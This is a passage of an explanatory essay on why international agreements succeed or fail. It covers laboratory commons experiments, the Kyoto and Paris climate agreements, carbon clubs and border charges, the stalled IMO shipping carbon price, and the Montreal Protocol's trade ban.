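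The timing of the effects also fits poorly with the enforcement view. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, when a state formally accepts a treaty, and none when they measured from its entry into force. If penalties caused most of the effects, the effects should grow once a treaty binds its members. Hoffman's team thinks that the negotiations themselves change what governments regard as normal. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are already changing course, in which case the treaty causes little of the early effect.

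Smaller negotiating forums also seemed to produce better results. All three views predict this, for the same reasons they predict trouble in an oil field with many parties.

The link between enforcement mechanisms and success may also not be causal, since governments may accept penalties only where they already intend to comply. Francois, Hoekman and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives Through Trade Agreements*, using data on more than 180 countries over several decades to examine trade agreement clauses on labour standards, the environment, and civil and political rights. They distinguished enforceable clauses from non-binding ones but found no consistent improvement from including such clauses. A legal right to penalise a partner may do little if governments prefer not to disrupt trade by using it.

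### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can measure how penalties change behavior by running the same game with and without them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk alone, fines alone and the two together. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that a promise without force behind it is only words.

Groups of eight subjects shared a resource that stood for something such as a pasture or a groundwater basin. In each round, every subject divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and the shared resource, whose return per token fell once the group put in too many. The group earned the most by investing 36 tokens in the resource, but selfish players would be expected to invest 64. Subjects chose anonymously and saw only the group's total after each round. Some groups had 10 tokens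 per person and others had 25, so a cheat in the second kind of group could overinvest by more.

Ostrom later reported the results as a share of the most that each group could have earned.

| Rules | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | almost 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | not tested | 39%, with the gain lost to the cost of fining |
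| One discussion, then fines | not tested | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Group agrees on its own fines | not tested | 93% |

In the 10-token game, talk alone was almost enough to make agreements hold. Before each round, subjects talked face to face and agreed how much everyone should invest, then chose privately at their terminals. They invested more than agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions. Standard theory predicted that talk would change nothing. The result is clear evidence against the claim that agreements need penalties to hold.

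With 25 tokens, the temptation to break agreements was greater. Subjects broke them 13% of the time and earned 62% of the maximum, still far more than −3%.

Fines worked badly when subjects could not talk. Subjects could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else, and they did so far more often than theory predicted. They mostly fined people who had invested too much. But some who were fined took revenge on those who had invested least, whom they suspected of fining them. Fines worked much better when subjects could talk once beforehand, presumably because everyone then knew what they were supposed to do.

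In a further test, Ostrom and her colleagues brought back experienced subjects and let each group decide whether to have fines, and how large. Four of the six groups agreed on a plan with fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke the plan 4% of the time. The other two groups earned 56%, and their members defected 42% of the time. The difference may partly reflect who was in each group, since people who can agree on a system of fines may also be better at cooperating without one.

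Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, also found that communication had a large positive effect on cooperation, and that face-to-face discussion worked considerably better than written messages. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news release from Arizona State University, reports that talk did more good than penalties in a game where subjects moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens from a shared resource.

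The evidence on combining talk and fines is less consistent. In some public-good games, fines added nothing once the players could talk. In others, where the most productive plan conflicted with an equal split, talk and fines together did better than either alone. Groups in those games still fell well short of the maximum because they compromised between productivity and equality.

These experiments had features that most real agreements lack. Everybody learned the total after each round, so they soon noticed any breach. The stakes were small, and the players could express their anger at the next meeting. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks often brought the cheat back into line, even though nobody knew who it was. If a rebuke counts as a penalty, then talk alone was not quite free of penalties, but this one takes very little effort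 and requires no authority or written rules.

### When a disaster supplies the penalty

Even without penalties, a party that breaks an agreement sometimes loses more than it saves. Suppose a lake will die unless ten towns together cut their pollution by 90 units, and each town would lose far more from a dead lake than it would spend on cutting 9 units. If the other nine have made their cuts, the tenth town does best to make its own, because otherwise the lake dies. The towns are in a stag hunt, so an agreement can hold once they trust each other to carry it out.

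This depends on knowing the limit. If scientists can only say that it is somewhere between 50 and 130 units, one town's 9 units will probably make no difference, and each town is again tempted to leave the cutting to the others. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten players, who could exchange proposals and non-binding pledges before contributing. Most groups avoided the disaster when they knew the limit, but they nearly always failed when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster mattered much less.

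Parties could talk equally freely in both versions, so the change in incentives explains the difference. The result suggests that better scientific knowledge of a threshold could sometimes strengthen an agreement as much as a penalty would. But if the threshold is hard to locate, a vivid warning about a catastrophe will not stop parties from cheating.

### Villages that enforce their own rules

Many communities have kept agreements about shared forests, pastures and water for generations without a government to enforce them. Ostrom cites a study by Wai Fung Lam of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Crude systems that farmers had built from mud, rock, timber and sticks produced higher yields than modern concrete and iron systems run by national agencies.

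These communities used penalties that they chose and applied themselves. Most had formal or informal ways to punish rule breakers, and successful ones tended to start with a very small penalty and raise it for repeat offenders. A small penalty does the punishers little harm, so they have less reason to waive it than if punishing meant ending all cooperation. Villagers also see each other's fields, so they notice breaches sooner.

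Outside authority sometimes weakened the protection of shared resources. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised land and water that local groups had managed. The local rules lost their legal standing, but the governments had too little money and staff to monitor the resources, so in practice anybody could use them. Poorly monitored government rules therefore protected the resources less than village rules that people monitored. States negotiating a treaty don't live side by side as villagers do, but they can meet regularly, monitor each other and start with small penalties.

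## Climate agreements since 1992

States cannot monitor each other as villagers do, but they have had many chances to talk about climate change. In 1992 they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but left open how much each country should cut. Its members have met every year since 1995 except 2020, with professional negotiators and a permanent staff. Emissions have kept rising, but growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's annual report on emissions.

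The members never agreed on a voting rule, so these conferences work by consensus, as the plastics talks do. They still produced two global agreements meant to limit emissions, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Both ran into their worst problems after negotiators settled the terms.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. Together they were to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding limits.

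Dividing up the limits was a hard bargaining problem. The Yale economist William Nordhaus argued in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that any such division is unstable. Suppose three regions can gain 300 by cooperating, and any two can decide how to share it. If they start with 100 each, two of them can agree on 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on without end. Nordhaus would rather have countries bargain over a single carbon price for all of them. His argument supports the bargaining-cost view up to a point, but the negotiators in Kyoto did settle on a list of limits.

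The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries without also limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve the protocol, and in 2001 President Bush rejected it, giving much the same reasons.

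Under its minimum participation clause, Kyoto would take effect only when 55 countries had joined, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States was out, Russia could block the treaty alone, and a few other countries were also in a position to hold out. In 2001 the remaining countries gave Japan, Canada and Russia generous credit for carbon stored in their forests. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia could meet its limit without cutting emissions, because it only had to stay at its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed.

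Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on emission permits from other countries.

Kyoto's rules included a penalty for missing a target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes had to make up 130 million tonnes in the next period, and could not sell permits in the meantime. But countries still had to negotiate their limits for the next period, so one that owed 130 million tonnes could ask for a limit 130 million tonnes looser or refuse to accept any limit. It could also leave, as Canada did. The protocol required a formal amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the members never adopted one. Japan and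 Russia took no limits for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that created that period did not come into force until 31 December 2020.

Nordhaus said countries had dropped out as soon as cutting emissions became costly because "there were no penalties for dropping out," according to IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014).

The countries that remained bound by their limits through 2012 all met them, a few by buying permits abroad. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, this is weak evidence of cooperation, because much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in eastern Europe, and the two countries that would have found it hardest to comply were no longer taking part.

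### Paris

Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge, renews it every five years, and reports on its progress. The agreement sets no penalty for missing a pledge, and its compliance committee may not impose one. Nearly every country joined.

Harstad describes Kyoto as deep but narrow and Paris as broad but shallow. The shallow type of agreement did better in his ten-country model, but he warns that two climate agreements are too few to learn much from without a theory.

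The UN Environment Programme compares the pledges with what it would take to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it. Staying below 1.5°C throughout is no longer possible. Countries emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and the table shows the change from that level.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts if countries carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
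| Cuts needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

In 2035, emissions would be 16 billion tonnes too high for this path even if countries also carried out the pledges that depend on outside help. They would be 6 billion tonnes too high to keep warming below 2°C, according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges.

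If countries carry out their pledges, the world will warm by about 2.6°C this century, 0.6°C above the 2°C limit. Under current policies it will warm by about 2.8°C, so failing to keep the pledges would add roughly 0.2°C. The main failure of the Paris Agreement is therefore that governments promise too little, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect of an agreement without penalties.

The outlook has improved since 2015. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* says that before the Paris Agreement, scientists thought the world could warm by as much as 5°C. It quotes the climate scientist Bill Hare as saying that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". It's hard to know how much of the improvement is due to Paris, because solar and wind power also grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and a government that builds solar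 panels because they are cheap is not making a sacrifice for other countries.

### The American exits

The United States joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left under President Trump, rejoined under President Biden and left again under Trump. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026. No other country has ever left the agreement (Schonhardt 2026, *So long, Paris*). The United States has also given notice that it is leaving the 1992 convention, and is set to leave on 27 February 2027 (United Nations 2026, *United States of America*, a formal notice to members).

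In November 2026, for the second year running, the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that 197 nations took part and that some delegates hoped the United States would return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to Antalya to press for cooperation, but their visit did not change the country's status (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

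The American exit has already raised forecasts of warming. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries carried out their pledges. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that the new figure of 2.6°C partly reflects the abandoned American pledge. The agency had also revised its estimates of past emissions. According to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*, American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70% of the total increase among countries whose emissions grew.

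The United States is now free riding on other countries' cuts. It left the Paris Agreement because the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, not because the talks had become too slow or too expensive. The gain from free riding had changed little between the two administrations.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus thinks countries will cut emissions deeply only if staying out of an agreement costs them something. He reasons that a country acting alone counts only the damage it suffers itself. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country with a tenth of the world's output suffers about $2.50 of this, so it will avoid only the tons that cost less than $2.50 to avoid. Ten such countries would each price carbon at a tenth of the efficient level. Real countries differ in size, and by the same reasoning their average price would be about 12% of the efficient one.

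Agreements without outside penalties do little better. Nordhaus finds that only groups of two or three are stable, for the same reasons that limited the ten-country coalition to three. If the ten countries pair off, each pair counts the damage to both members and sets a price of $5, a fifth of the efficient price.

The climate club adds a trade penalty for countries that don't join. Its members agree to keep their domestic carbon prices at or above a target, such as $25 a ton, using any mix of taxes and permits. They also charge a tariff of perhaps 2% on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions.

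His figures for the United States show why a country might join. If it stayed out, it would emit about 800 million tons more each year. Each ton does $25 of damage, $4 of it to the United States and $21 to other countries, so staying out would cost the others about $16 billion. If the cost of avoiding one more ton rises steadily from $4 to $25, avoiding all 800 million tons costs the United States about $8.4 billion more than it gains in avoided damage. But if all the other countries imposed a 2% tariff, it would lose $10 billion, so it does better to join.

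If the damage from a ton and the target price both doubled to $50, the United States would have to avoid twice as many tons at twice the net cost per ton. Joining would then cost it about $34 billion, and a 2% tariff would no longer be enough. A higher carbon price needs a higher tariff. Nordhaus calculated that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries if the target price was at most about $50 a ton.

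The club also avoids the problem of the nine countries that hurt themselves when they punished a cheat. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so members would have no reason to waive the penalty. In the model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even if it were the only member and applied its tariff to every other country.

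If tariffs benefit the country that charges them, a government can charge them for any reason, including to punish countries that join a climate club. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law so that it would allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. The club would therefore need an agreement on trade before it could enforce one on climate. He compared the club to free trade or physics in a vacuum, which never exist in pure form. He did not say how a club would get started, and nobody has set up one with a uniform tariff.

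### Europe's carbon border charge

The closest existing example is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began charging for imports on 1 January 2026 after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, at the price European producers pay for emission permits.

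Suppose that making a tonne of steel abroad releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and that European permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer's full charge is then €160. If the exporting country has already charged the steelmaker €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer pays €60. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself by pricing carbon at home.

The charge is still small. European steelmakers and other heavy industries used to get most of their permits for free, and the EU is phasing this out by 2034. To treat imports equally, in 2026 it charges imports from a foreign plant that matches the EU's benchmark for only about 2.5% of their emissions. On the steel in the example, that would be about €4. Importers start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in 2027, so it is too early to see much effect on trade.

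Some exporting countries began to respond to the EU's border charge before anyone had paid it. In 2025, Turkey passed a climate law that provides for an emission permit market, and China extended its own permit market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both had been considering such steps for some time, so the charge may have sped them up without being the only cause. Russia brought a complaint about the charge to the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India has repeatedly objected that it is unfair to developing countries. In an August 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge.

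Nordhaus calls this kind of measure a carbon duty and expects little from it, because it taxes only the carbon in goods that cross the border, which is a minority of emissions. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions in the United States, but the country exports less than 1% of its electricity. A country could also price carbon in its export industries but not in its power stations, or send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The 2% tariff would apply to everything a country sells to the club, whether or not making it released any carbon, because Nordhaus wants to punish a country's refusal to cut its total emissions.

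The new permit markets in Turkey and China suggest that he may have been slightly too pessimistic, because such markets can later grow to cover more industries. But the EU designed its charge mainly to protect its own producers from competitors who pay nothing for carbon, and countries can satisfy it without joining anything.

### A carbon price for ships

Shipping causes about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, agreed in 2023 to bring these emissions to net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 to approve the Net-Zero Framework, which would require large ships to use steadily cleaner fuels from 2028. Ships that missed the targets would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne of emissions, depending on how far they fell short, and some of the money would help developing countries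 clean up their fleets.

Shipping is one of the few cases where outsiders can't easily free ride. Under the existing treaty on pollution from ships, ports inspect foreign ships and give no better treatment to those from countries outside the treaty. A ship flying an outsider's flag would still have to comply whenever it called at a member's port. Staying out would therefore save a country's shipowners little money, so a government that disliked the framework had good reason to stop it altogether.

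Before the final vote planned for October 2025, the United States threatened countries that supported the framework with visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on their officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Adoption would have needed two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 49 had voted for the framework and the 57 against, it would have received 46%, down from 80% in April.

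The next year of talks ended with another delay. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework survived September's negotiations largely intact. But a working group in November could not agree on a text, and some delegations began to argue that mandatory payments fell outside the pollution treaty. On 30 November the IMO gave the day set aside for resuming the October 2025 session to its ordinary committee, so there was no vote on the framework, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

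The committee finished on 4 December 2026 with the outline of a weaker deal. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes its main changes. The two sets of targets would start as a single set, and the text does not specify how strict that set would be or when it would split. Companies that missed the targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the money. This idea came from a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Tonga complained that the text only put off the hard arguments until the next meeting, and Tuvalu's foreign minister spoke of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

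Most countries still wanted the original design. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blamed a handful of countries for the delay. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He thought forcing a decision would make it harder to write the detailed rules and set up verification afterwards (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable because the framework depends on ports to enforce it, and some of the largest are in countries that oppose it. But waiting for unity gives the opponents what they want for as long as they refuse to agree. Talks on the new text will resume in April 2027.

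The bargaining-cost view does not explain this case well. The members had a finished text, a voting rule and a majority in favour. Their difficulty was that the United States penalized voting yes. It used the tool that Nordhaus recommended, a penalty unrelated to the climate problem, but aimed it at the countries that wanted to cooperate. The industry would have preferred a decision. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) quotes the International Chamber of Shipping as saying that firms urgently needed certainty before investing in ships that use new fuels.

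### Winners and losers at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that economists have misread climate politics, and that conflict within countries drives climate policy more than the fear that other countries will free ride. Coal companies, their workers and heavy industry lose from a carbon price, while makers of clean technology and people who care about the climate gain from it. A government's policy depends on which side is stronger.

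They tested the free-riding view using government statistics, archives and interviews with officials. They expected that if governments worried mainly about free riders, each would act when others acted and hold back when others did, and few would act without a treaty that restrained free riding. They found little sign of either pattern. Governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries were doing, with or without such a treaty. Much of the other evidence fitted both theories equally well. For example, the American senators who complained in 1997 that China had no limits may have been worried about free riding or looking for a respectable way to protect their coal and car industries.

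*Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (Kennard and Schnakenberg 2023), a reply, defends the standard theory. The basic model seems to have survived the test. It predicts that countries will do too little, not that they will do nothing. In Nordhaus's version, a country with a tenth of the world's output prices carbon at $2.50 a ton whatever the others charge, because each ton does it the same harm however much they emit. It therefore acts without a treaty and does not react to what the others do, as Aklin and Mildenberger observed.

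A better test is whether countries do more than their own interest would justify. The European Union produces about a sixth of the world's output. Even if a ton of carbon dioxide did $100 of damage, the top of the range that Nordhaus considered, the EU's share of that damage would justify a price of only about $17. Its emission permits have mostly cost more than €50 since 2021, though they cover less than half of its emissions. A simple free-riding model has trouble explaining this. Under the domestic view, strong green parties and clean industries can explain it, although the EU may also put the damage much higher than $100.

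The American exits are also evidence for the domestic view. The national costs and benefits of climate policy were similar in 2024 and 2025, yet the government went from making a new pledge to abandoning it. No other country followed the United States out of Paris, though one might have expected some to do so if each were cooperating only because the others did.

Neither point shows that free riding is harmless. Even if environmentalists won every domestic argument in a country with 1% of the world's output, 99% of the benefit of its cuts would go to foreigners. Free riding also helps those who lose from climate policy to win at home, because they can say that the country will pay while others do nothing. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* links the two accounts in a similar way. Fossil fuel producers bear most of the cost of action, so they lobby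 against it or pass the cost on to consumers, which helps to turn climate change into a global collective action problem.

Domestic conflict can sometimes help a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider governments that expect to lose office. Each would like its successors to protect the environment, but would rather spend money on its own priorities while in power. It may join a treaty in order to tie its successors' hands. In their model, the members choose the cuts that are best for the group as a whole, and the number that will stay in, m, satisfies

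m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/s²).

β measures how consistent governments are over time. It is 1 if they treat their successors' decisions as they would their own, and lower if power changes hands often between parties that want different things. The spillover s is the harm a country's pollution does to each of the other countries, divided by the harm it does at home.

If β is 1, the limit is three countries, as before. If β is 0.8 and the pollution does ten times as much harm at home as in any other country (s is 0.1), the limit rises to eight. Carbon dioxide does equal harm wherever it comes from, so s is 1 and the limit stays at three however low β is. Climate treaties gain from this effect only to the extent that cutting emissions also brings local benefits, such as cleaner air in cities that burn a lot of coal.

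Harstad and Kessler also found that for every deep treaty among a few countries there is a shallow one among many that all countries prefer. Paris is a treaty of the second kind. But a treaty can bind a future government only if leaving it is difficult, and a party can leave Paris by giving a year's notice. Trump announced the second American withdrawal on his first day back in office.

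## The ozone agreement and its trade measures

A government can leave the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, almost as easily as it can leave the Paris Agreement. But the remaining members would then have to stop buying the regulated chemicals from it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and no government has left. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), world emissions of the chemicals fell by more than 95%.

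On paper, ozone depletion looked much like climate change. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone. Some CFCs last a century or more and spread around the world, so a country that kept using them would still benefit from other countries' cuts.

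The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1983 it began asking other countries to do the same, which would have cost the United States almost nothing. European governments refused, and Britain in particular wanted to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and by 1986 American companies were making progress on substitutes. In September 1987 more than sixty countries met in Montreal and agreed on a treaty eight days later. The danger now looked greater and avoiding it looked less expensive, though negotiating was no cheaper than before.

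### What members agreed to

The original text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. No member could exempt itself from any provision.

The limits applied to both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. If they had applied only to production, a member could have closed its factories and bought CFCs from outsiders. Economists call this leakage, because pollution that members give up moves to countries outside the agreement.

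If members cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits, a two-thirds majority that accounts for at least half of the members' consumption can also do so, and the decision binds those who voted against it. This works like the majority clauses in government bonds, since each government accepts the rule when it joins. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. By 1998 they had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times, as Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*.

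### Why staying out stopped paying

The treaty required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year after it took effect. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), Barrett argues that such a ban can make every country prefer to join once enough others have joined.

A made-up example with ten countries shows how. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 3 and gives each of the ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each country also gains 1 from trading CFCs and related goods with each other country, and the ban ends all such trade between members and outsiders. The table shows what a country gains or loses compared with having no treaty.

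| Other countries that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Without the trade ban, a country is always better off by 2 if it stays out, so nobody joins, even though each of the ten countries would gain 7 if they all did. With the ban, each new member gives an outsider 1 in protection but takes away 1 in trade, so an outsider ends up with 0 however many countries join. A country is better off joining once six others have, and by 7 if all nine others have.

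The ban on trade with non-members turns the decision to join into something like a stag hunt, with two stable outcomes, one where everybody joins and one where nobody does. The first few members would lose heavily because they would cut themselves off from most of their trade.

The entry threshold, a minimum participation clause, removes that risk. If the treaty in the example takes effect only when seven countries have joined, the early signatories lose nothing while they wait. The seventh gains 1 by joining, and later members gain more, so no country can lose by signing. The real treaty needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The share mattered more than the number, because a trade ban by eleven very small countries would not have threatened anyone. The parties met the threshold in time for the treaty to take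 effect on 1 January 1989.

### Would members have carried out the ban?

In the example, the ban also hurts the members. If nine countries have joined, each loses 1 by refusing to trade with the tenth, so they might want to drop the ban. Barrett thinks the real treaty's threat to ban trade was credible mainly because of leakage. If members closed their CFC factories but still traded with outsiders, the outsiders could expand their own factories and sell to the members' customers. That would undo part of the cut and take business from the members' companies. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, warned that other manufacturers might move production to countries outside the treaty. Members therefore had their own reasons to keep out the imports.

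The treaty also discouraged members from exporting CFCs to non-members. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract these exports from its calculated consumption, so every tonne it sold to a non-member counted against its own allowance. Developing-country members could not export CFCs to non-members at all.

The treaty also required members to extend the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They then had to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. Experts judged this last ban impracticable and members never adopted it, but countries hoping to export electronics in the late 1980s could not have known that. Members later extended the import ban to further groups of chemicals, according to UNEP's *Article 4*.

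A non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data could still trade as before. A government that did not want to sign the treaty could therefore avoid the trade ban, which applied to countries that kept polluting.

According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. This makes the threat's effect hard to measure, since there would also be no record of penalties if it had been unnecessary. The best evidence is the case of Russia, which threatened in the 1990s to miss its targets. The other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. He argues more generally that an agreement strong enough to deter countries from staying out can also deter members from cheating, because a member can gain at most roughly as much by cheating as it would by staying out, and smaller breaches need smaller penalties.

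The ban probably conflicted with trade law, which generally forbids countries to discriminate between trading partners. By 2000 no country had challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Nearly every country had joined the treaty, so few were left outside it to object.

### Extra time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90% of the CFC problem. The treaty allowed a developing country to delay each cut by ten years as long as it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. Unlike under Kyoto, developing countries were expected to make the same cuts as everyone else, only later.

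The delay was not enough to persuade some developing countries to join. China and India were still outside the agreement in late 1989, although both knew about the trade ban. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This order of events suggests that the money mattered, but the import ban also took effect in 1990, so the two influences are hard to separate. A large country that could supply its own market had less to fear from a ban than a small one.

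Another reason for the payments, according to Barrett, is that it would be unfair to threaten a country with no interest in the ozone layer. Suppose one of the ten countries in the example gets no benefit from protecting the ozone layer. If the other nine have joined, it loses 9 in trade by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins, but it is still worse off than if the treaty had never existed. A payment of 3 would make up for that.

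Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007, with shares based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Payments alone do not remove free riding, because each rich country would prefer that the others pay. Barrett thinks the payments moved the problem from getting poor countries to make cuts to getting rich countries to contribute.

The design of the payments matters too. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could meet part of their limits by buying credits for emission cuts in poor ones. Barrett cites an estimate by Michael Wara that eliminating the gas at these factories would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. A factory could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant, so it had a reason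 to make more refrigerant. The Multilateral Fund covers the costs of switching, which gives factories less reason to expand.

### Was the problem easy?

Sunstein offers a rival explanation for the treaty's success. He argues that the United States backed it because it had so much to gain, and that the ozone problem was never a standard prisoner's dilemma. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the benefits and costs to the United States, in 1985 dollars, and projected how much ozone the world would lose.

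| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Each country in the ten-country example pays 3 for a phase-out that is worth only 1 to itself. But the EPA estimated that the United States' cuts would cost it $21 billion and be worth $1,373 billion to it even if no other country joined, so it had no reason to free ride.

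The EPA may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, as Sunstein concedes, but the White House's economists reached a similar conclusion. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a May 1987 memo from the Council of Economic Advisers, Moore estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States. He valued those lives at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. He estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. He did not count non-fatal cancers or cataracts.

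Other evidence supports Sunstein. American consumers had more than halved their demand for spray cans before the 1978 ban, and many countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than the treaty required. Few companies made CFCs, and they were also the best placed to make the substitutes. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable".

The United States still needed other countries. On these figures, American action alone would have saved hardly any ozone by 2100, because use of the chemicals would have grown elsewhere. Many of the countries where use was growing had less to gain from acting, because their people were mostly dark-skinned and the skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. Sunstein accepts that developing countries needed payments. European governments would have gained from protecting the ozone layer, but they wanted only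 a freeze when the Americans were proposing a 95% cut. The treaty's 50% cut was a compromise.

The treaty was also part of the reason the problem was easy. By closing the market for CFCs everywhere, it made DuPont keener to develop substitutes, which the company could now expect to sell all over the world. The substitutes then turned out to be cheaper than expected.

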